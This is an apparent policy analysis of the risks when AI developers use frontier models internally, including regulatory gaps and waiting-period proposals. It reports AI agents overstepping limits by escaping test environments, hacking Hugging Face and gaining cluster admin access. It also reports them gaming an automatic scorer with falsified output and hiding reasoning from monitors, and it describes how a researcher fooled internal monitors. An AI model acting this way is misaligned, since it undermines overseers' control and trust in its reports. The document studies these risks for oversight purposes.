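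The memo's argument about access is its strongest part. The memo was written for the US government and uses examples such as models on classified networks, but the argument also applies to AI companies, where agents write much of the code and work on research clusters. At Anthropic, for example, an unmonitored agent's work led to the deletion of many jobs on a sensitive cluster. But authorised access is too narrow a test, because the agents in OpenAI's July incidents began with very little of it and gained the rest of their access themselves.

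The memo cites laboratory tests in which models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work or tried to copy their own weights. But Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model that does this in an artificial test won't necessarily do it at work. The definition also covers careless harm, and the deleted jobs are a real example. Organisations therefore have good reason to plan for mistakes and for agents that exceed their instructions. Evidence of deliberate, long-term betrayal still comes mostly from experiments.

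The claim that models can hide their actions also comes largely from tests, in which models have lied or tried to disable oversight. These tests don't establish whether models could hide their actions from a company that was looking for them, and in early 2026 outside testers found models poor at this.

The gap in the rules exists for US agencies but doesn't apply as directly to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both had monitors designed for agents before July, but OpenAI's didn't cover the evaluations where the trouble started.

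Apollo goes too far when it calls the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. One employee's dishonesty is little evidence about the others, but every agent that runs on the same weights may share the same fault. Requiring two approvals for a sensitive change protects much less if both approvers are copies of one model. On the other hand, a company can read an agent's written reasoning, put the agent in the same situation a thousand times, and shut down every copy at once. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human and obscures other problems. The word "insider" can mislead in the same way if a company applies its staff rules to agents without considering these differences.

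Apollo's practical advice applies even if the comparison is inexact. Apollo recommends adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring, and controls that still prevent harm if a model gets past both.

Unlike employees, AI agents increasingly help train their successors. The Decoder relays Anthropic's warning about what could happen if AI fully automates its own development: faults that are rare in today's models could become more common and harder to explain with each generation, until people can no longer control the systems. Anthropic hasn't reported that this is happening, but the risk is a reason to check agents' work on training more carefully than their work on, say, internal websites.

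### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest outside test of these risks is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential details could be published, and then wrote the public report.

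METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them).

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that checking progress took few resources. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

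To assess agents' motives, METR looked at real incidents and at cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The lack of known cases makes a patient, hidden campaign less likely, though an agent can cause serious trouble without seeking power.

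On opportunity, METR found that monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models did this kind of planning in readable text, so METR thought models would find it very hard to disable the monitors. This argument holds only while models need readable reasoning for hard tasks.

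METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it very robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This conclusion assumes that the company investigates. A small deployment that nobody looks for could last much longer than METR's statement about robustness might suggest.

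METR calls the exercise a pilot and acknowledges its limits. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could have left without the public finding out. Companies could remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It says its need to keep good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, so METR was more independent than in some of its earlier work.

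METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second Frontier Risk Report had appeared by early December. METR published narrower work instead. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They tested public models and found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's estimate of what agents could do in March is therefore probably too low for December, and nobody has published an updated estimate across the four companies.

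### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

In July, agents at OpenAI escaped the company's isolated test environments. They broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI adds in its technical report that only a few employees used this model. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

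The company was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' models have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and set up an improvised message board to share information with other agents. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

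Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part in the attack.

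The agents mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained some falsified output. The falsifications were small, easy to notice, and meant for the scorer. In a shorter account of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 5 July, security staff investigated an outage that the agents had caused, and over the next day they fixed the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed two days after the investigation began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before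 Hugging Face breach* (2026) also notes that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, because agents had received rewards for similar tricks.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day started an investigation, which led OpenAI to its own agents on 20 July.

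Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it was able to stop it. It reported shutting down the model family's work and locking down its weights by 23 July, though it found another little-used checkpoint on 29 July. This fits METR's conclusion from March, except that these agents weren't a rogue deployment in the strict sense, because OpenAI had started them itself. However, the company didn't know what they were doing. The late discovery of the checkpoint shows why a company needs an inventory of its weights before an emergency.

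### Isolation and the risk of theft

The incidents are strong evidence that a test environment can be much less isolated than its owner believes. An environment with no direct internet connection can still share services with machines that have one. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws, so fixing only the known ones would not have been enough. OpenAI has since added separate layers of network protection and stronger isolation for untrusted code, so that one failure doesn't expose everything else.

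Monitoring also failed, because OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI later concluded, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A company should monitor experiments as well as everyday work, which takes little extra effort.

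These results don't show how often agents would fail in ordinary internal use, because the test combined impossible tasks, missing safeguards and, for some agents, far more computing power than customers' models can use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A teacher model that writes training data inside a well-designed system may be much safer than the same model in an attack test. OpenAI ran those experiments itself, after the incident, and the independent investigators didn't assess its safeguards.

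There is less evidence about theft of weights. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents took or tried to take weights, and the investigators found that the agents were looking for information about the test. One private file they downloaded was 731 megabytes. A teacher model with 10 terabytes of weights would be more than 13,000 times as large.

But administrator access to a research cluster is the kind of access a weight thief would want, and METR's investigation didn't cover how far the agents got into OpenAI's systems. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped check the main findings. An egress limit of 100 megabits a second protects weights only if it applies to every way out of the network, and the agents found ways out that OpenAI had not intended.

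So an assessor should raise the estimated chance that an agent could reach a sensitive system, without assuming it would then try to copy itself. The more immediate danger may be a person using such agents to steal weights, since that person would give them a goal that the July agents seem to have lacked.

### What withholding adds

Most of these risks come from using the model internally and would remain if the company also sold it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in the July attack too, and Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The internal model was responsible for far more, but it had also been specially trained to be persistent, so we can't infer from the difference how much secrecy contributed.

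Withholding a model can add risk because the model may not go through the checks that come before a release. OpenAI now plans to test for misalignment throughout a model's life, including in models that it uses only internally or as teachers for distillation. It also stopped work on models derived from the one behind the July attack. Both measures matter for a withheld teacher because models distilled from it can inherit its faults.

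Fewer outside users also means fewer independent chances to notice a fault. Heavy internal use can still produce rare faults. One that occurred once in every 100 million decisions would have appeared about ten times in the work of Anthropic's agents in August. But somebody has to recognise it, and employees tend to use a model for a narrower range of work than the public does. They may also have become used to its odd behaviour, or have reasons not to delay a project by reporting it.

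Outsiders can sometimes notice the effects of a model they can't use. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. But Hugging Face noticed only because the damage had reached its systems, and it couldn't have identified the model by testing it. A lack of outside reports is therefore weak evidence that a withheld model is behaving well. Moody describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew for months before the public did.

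Assessments tied to product launches make the problem worse, because a model that is never released doesn't trigger one. METR prefers to assess each company at regular intervals, regardless of what it is selling. Developers have begun to give outsiders access between launches. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. A few specialists with access to internal records can find things that millions of customers would miss, such as a monitor that doesn't cover a test. But they can't reproduce the variety of ways the public uses a model, and under voluntary arrangements the company still decides whom to invite.

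## Deciding whether to hold the strongest model back, and what to report

If a company's internal evaluators find that its strongest model isn't safe enough, the company has five main options for what to do with it.

| Choice | Who can use the model | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Anyone who pays | Weights on every serving machine, and answers that people can copy or misuse |
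| Restricted access | Vetted customers | The same, on a smaller scale |
| Narrow products | Customers, but only for functions the developer has built | Weights on the machines behind the product, and its limited output |
| Internal use only | Staff and their agents | Weights on research machines, and whatever insiders and agents do with the model |
| No use | Nobody | Stored copies of the weights |

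Developers have tried four of these options. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone, restricted access to Mythos 5, and kept Model 2 inside the company. OpenAI stopped work on models derived from the one behind its July incidents.

Narrow products are the least familiar option. Mills reports that some people see them as a way to keep frontier models inside the companies while outsiders still benefit, through products for business, science or mathematics. A company might sell a service that takes the description of a protein and returns ten candidate drugs. Customers couldn't ask it to break into a bank, and ten chemical formulas would teach a rival's model very little. But the developer has to build a product for each purpose, and customers lose every use it didn't think of. (A service that designs drugs might also design poisons, so it would still need safeguards.)

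Some insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic would go further and stop training new models entirely.

### Reasons to hold back, and reasons not to

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, the company put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with classifiers in place. In this case, holding back seems mainly to have given Anthropic time to build safeguards.

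Another reason to hold the strongest model back is that competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't query. Delaney and colleagues think developers may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because such models would also speed up their competitors.

The risk of theft is a weaker reason to hold the strongest model back than it looks. Delaney and colleagues judge that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But when the student is nearly as valuable as the teacher, a small rise in the risk of theft from inside the company can cancel any security advantage of holding the teacher back.

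But if the company holds its strongest model back, it gives up revenue, and customers lose the model's help. Software makers, for example, can't use it to find flaws before criminals do. Independent researchers can't test the model. The company also gains an advantage nobody else has, which matters to anyone who worries about one company becoming too powerful.

Holding a model back also does nothing to make it safe for the company's own staff to use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. OpenAI's answer was about releases, which it said new safety requirements could slow. (OpenAI has separately said that it will test models it uses only internally.)

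### Patel's case against secret internal models

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no developer be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days.

1. Some people think the companies' best models are too dangerous to release, because a determined user might get past the refusals and the monitors might not notice.
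2. Building the next model is the most dangerous work a model can do. Agents in the data centre could poison the successor's training data or leave holes in the test environments for it to escape through.
3. To make a model safe for the public, a developer has to solve only some of the problems that it must solve before trusting the model with that work. If its monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a rogue group of agents either.
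4. A developer that won't trust the public with a model therefore shouldn't let the model build its successor.
5. Without a rule, developers will do it anyway, because releasing their best models will cost them more and benefit them less.

Much of the cost of the last step comes from tedious work. To release a model, a company has to build classifiers and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model in skills such as designing slides. None of this helps its research. Patel also expects releases to become unpopular once each new model threatens another group of jobs. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's sales.

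The LessWrong post *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the figures behind this prediction. Patel took them from a leaked letter by Situational Awareness, an investment fund. According to the letter, about a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and more than 70% of the company's computing goes on training, experiments and its own use of Claude. The 70% figure fits the estimate that Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill on serving customers. If the figure for Anthropic's share of Claude use is correct, a model kept for its staff might still need a great many machines.

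AI companies still have a financial reason to release their best models. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, and it gets more than 80% of its revenue from models six months old or less. If it stopped releasing its best models, customers could soon move to a competitor, and Anthropic would have less money for the chips its research needs. Patel's prediction depends on a company eventually being able to pay for research without those customers.

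In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been on public sale. Patel doesn't want developers to release every model or skip the safeguards. Public models could even refuse to do advanced AI research, so foreign competitors couldn't use them to build successors during the 90 days.

### How long a new model should wait

Patel was amending a proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing the frontier.

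*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposed speed limit, under which a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

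Anthropic has taken a smaller step on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment.

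The rules count days from different starting points, which matters as much as the number of days. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Suppose that the model finished training that day, and that the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June counts as its public release.

| Rule | Clock starts | Earliest use in building a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | End of training | 10 March |
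| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | End of training | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days | General release | 7 September |

Fifteen weeks of the wait under Patel's rule come from the time between internal use and general release. A developer could shorten the wait by releasing sooner. Patel wants developers to have that incentive, but it could also tempt them to release a model before its safeguards are ready.

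The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, has modelled the effects of such waits. In its model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The delay to AI research automation is therefore roughly as long as the wait. Six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay.

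These are median results with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording, however, covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps.

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, and that the US probably can't slow down for that long without an agreement with China.

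*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions Amodei's starting assumption that careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, and argues that by trying to lead, the company pushes others to race as well. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause. Anyone who shares Mowshowitz's doubts has little reason to be reassured by a 14-day wait when the company itself decides which models must wait.

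Neither waiting period clearly covers a company that withholds its strongest model but uses it to train a smaller one for sale. The smaller model isn't obviously a successor, and it may not count as a frontier model. But it can inherit the stronger model's faults, and staff can then use it to help build the next large model. A law would have to state whether a waiting period applies to training a weaker model.

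### Where the two risks differ

Patel is right about models that developers hold back because they can't control them. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A model like that can do harm without a malicious customer, and it has more access on a research cluster than in a chat window. Most of the activity in OpenAI's July incidents came from a model that the company never planned to release.

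Misuse is different because it depends on who uses the model. Suppose 100 million people use a model, one in a million of them wants to build a weapon, each of those tries 1,000 prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards. Then 100 people make 100,000 attempts, and about ten attempts succeed. At the same rates, a company with 5,000 employees would expect 0.0005 successes. The real figure could be much higher, because spies try to get jobs at AI companies and some staff use versions that refuse nothing. But it would have to be 20,000 times higher to match the risk from public use.

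A model might never cause trouble on its own, yet a clever user might still persuade it to help make a weapon. Such a model would be a bad one to release, but it may be reasonable to use for research. Patel overlooks this case in the third step of the argument.

That step also depends on treating two different kinds of monitor as one. A classifier for a public product has to decide almost immediately, without annoying millions of honest customers. An internal monitor can read the model's reasoning and pause a risky command for a person to review, so it may catch things that a public classifier would miss. But people can check only a tiny fraction of what the agents do.

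Ninety days of public use without trouble would also be weaker evidence than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia accepts that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, but doubts that a trouble-free release shows the model is safe for that work. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, its users will never see how the model behaves when doing that research. A commercial product's instructions and software can also make a model behave much better than it does without them, as OpenAI found after the July incidents. Evaluators would learn more by spending the 90 days testing the model on research tasks in a copy of the company's own environment.

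Fear of copying or theft has no bearing on whether a model would sabotage its successor. Patel's rule would make copying easier, since competitors could collect the model's answers for three months before its developer could use it to build anything. Refusing AI research tasks wouldn't prevent copying, because a copy can learn general reasoning from ordinary answers.

A developer should write down why it is holding a model back before it decides how staff may use it. If it fears misuse, restricted access or a narrow product may be enough, and internal use can continue with controls on insiders. If it fears theft, it should put the model on fewer and better-protected machines. If it can't control the model, internal use is the most dangerous kind, so it should also keep the model away from training data, research clusters and the software that monitors it.

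### What developers have to file

Three sets of rules at least partly cover the internal use of frontier models. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text on internal use but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and a Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can comply.

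| Rules | What triggers the duty | What the developer provides | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Being a large frontier developer | A framework that covers risks from internal use | The public, with redactions |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Three months passing, or another reasonable schedule | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state regulator, in confidence |
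| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | A report within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE | A critical safety incident | A report within 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| RAISE | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | A registration statement, renewed every two years | The same New York office |
| EU Code | Having a model that the Act covers | A general safety and security framework | The EU's AI Office |
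| EU Code | Placing a model on the market | A detailed report on the model | The EU's AI Office |
| EU Code | A serious incident | A report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office |

Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In both states, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. Each new deployment requires a public transparency report, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one. The general promises in the published framework and the confidential summaries would cover a withheld teacher model.

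The developer must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that neither law defines "extensively." Delaney and colleagues add that the laws require a developer to follow its own risk management plan but set no minimum standard for it.

New York's incident rules could cover some behaviour that harms nobody. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from an insurance publisher, quotes a definition that includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It isn't clear how this would apply to something like the July incidents, when OpenAI's agents were in a test that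 measured hacking rather than deception.

An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use, and members of the public can also file reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk says the new office and the state's Attorney General will both be able to enforce parts of the law.

California requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to update them every month on the investigation. New York's law has no equivalent. When no customer can see a model, such an employee may be the only person able and willing to tell a regulator about a problem.

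### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built around them. The rules for systems apply once the provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying it for the provider's own use. The rules for general-purpose models mention only placing a model on the market, so they might seem not to cover a model that stays inside the company.

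Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers most such models. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal agent is such a system because it needs tools and connections to do its work.

The Act also has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers models and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper interpret both narrowly. On their reading, the first would exempt, for example, a model that safety researchers train to misbehave in order to study it, but not one that speeds up commercial product development. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives arguments on both sides and leaves the question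 open.

The narrow interpretation is more convincing for agents that write most of a company's code, since they are clearly in everyday service. It is harder to apply to tests, which are the subject of the first real dispute. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's escapes from test environments. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, and it asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report.

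Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts these tests beyond the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

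The research model behind most of the July attack might fall under Article 2(8), because OpenAI never meant to sell it. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI had been selling it to approved customers since June. If any of those customers were in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that this model had never reached the market.

The Code of Practice mentions internal use more directly. It counts a company's own use of a model as use, treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and requires protection against models that copy themselves off the company's systems or commit sabotage. The detailed model report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop others. That would be very useful to know about a withheld teacher, but the company has to file the report only when it places a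 model on the market.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper studied these rules and a proposed US federal law in January 2026 and found three gaps. The first is unclear scope. Terms like "extensive" use are undefined and the EU exempts research, so a company can reasonably disagree with a regulator about whether a model is covered.

The second gap is that assessments happen at fixed points while internal models keep changing. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it every day in February and give it new tools. By March the model could be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new report. California's summaries will eventually cover the model, but they may not show how much it has changed. The EU's Code requires an update when capabilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material.

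The third gap is a lack of information, and it matters most for a withheld teacher. Customers, researchers and journalists notice a new product, but a regulator may not know that an internal model exists, in which case it can't request documents about it. New York's register will list developers but not their models. Even the quarterly reports contain summaries rather than test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

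Amodei's proposal would narrow the third gap by requiring every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports this requirement. It would also help with the second gap, because an evaluator who is there every week can see a model change between reports.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

The laws let developers decide much of what to include in their reports, and two groups have suggested what the reports should cover. Charnock and colleagues would include every model that does privileged work, whether or not it is on sale. Delaney and colleagues focus on systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards, or were trained in a new way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out.

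A developer with a withheld teacher should use the wider definition to list its models and the narrower one to decide which to examine most closely. Otherwise it could leave out a student that is on sale but also helps train later models.

Both groups want a report at least every three months, and sooner after an important change. Delaney and colleagues set a 14-day deadline if a change undermines the developer's safety case, the structured argument that using the model is acceptably safe. The safety case should cover the same three factors as METR's assessment of four companies: means, motive and opportunity. An argument that the model isn't capable enough to do harm will weaken with each new model. If the argument is that safeguards would stop the model, people need to test those safeguards regularly by trying to break them. Delaney and colleagues expect the case will eventually rest mostly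 on evidence that the model has no motive to cause harm, which is the hardest of the three factors to measure.

They also suggest judging an internal model by how much risk it adds beyond that of models the public can already use. This standard becomes harder to meet as the gap between internal and public models grows.

Publishing some details would help an attacker or a misbehaving model. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a confidential annex for the regulator. Charnock and colleagues prefer short public summaries, with the sensitive details going to regulators or trusted evaluators. They concede that outsiders may not be able to verify a report, but note that a written record makes a false claim riskier for the company if the truth comes out later.

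The checklist combines the two proposals and takes the more cautious option where they differ. Asterisks mark the four subjects that Charnock and colleagues would put first.

| Subject | Can be public | For a regulator or trusted evaluator only |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities* | How the internal model broadly differs from public ones; scores on a few standard benchmarks | Full test methods and results; detailed figures on computing |
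| Links to other models | Which served models it helped to train, after a short delay | The same information before those models go on sale |
| Uses | Types of work, such as coding or writing training data; how long agents typically run without direction | The exact training pipelines and permissions involved |
| Human review* | How experts check changes to the training pipeline | The share of changes they check, and the faults they find |
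| Safeguards* | A general description, and whether anyone has tried to defeat them | How the monitors work, what they miss and how often they raise false alarms |
| Worrying behaviour* | What the company looks for and how it plans to respond | Detailed incident records and weaknesses it hasn't fixed |
| Access | The rules on who may use the model | How many people can prompt it, fine-tune it, reach its weights or use versions with fewer safeguards |
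| Insider threats | That a confidential annex exists | Staff vetting, security violations and the results of simulated attacks |
| Safety case | The conclusion, the best arguments against it, the main uncertainties and the reasons for any omissions | The full evidence |
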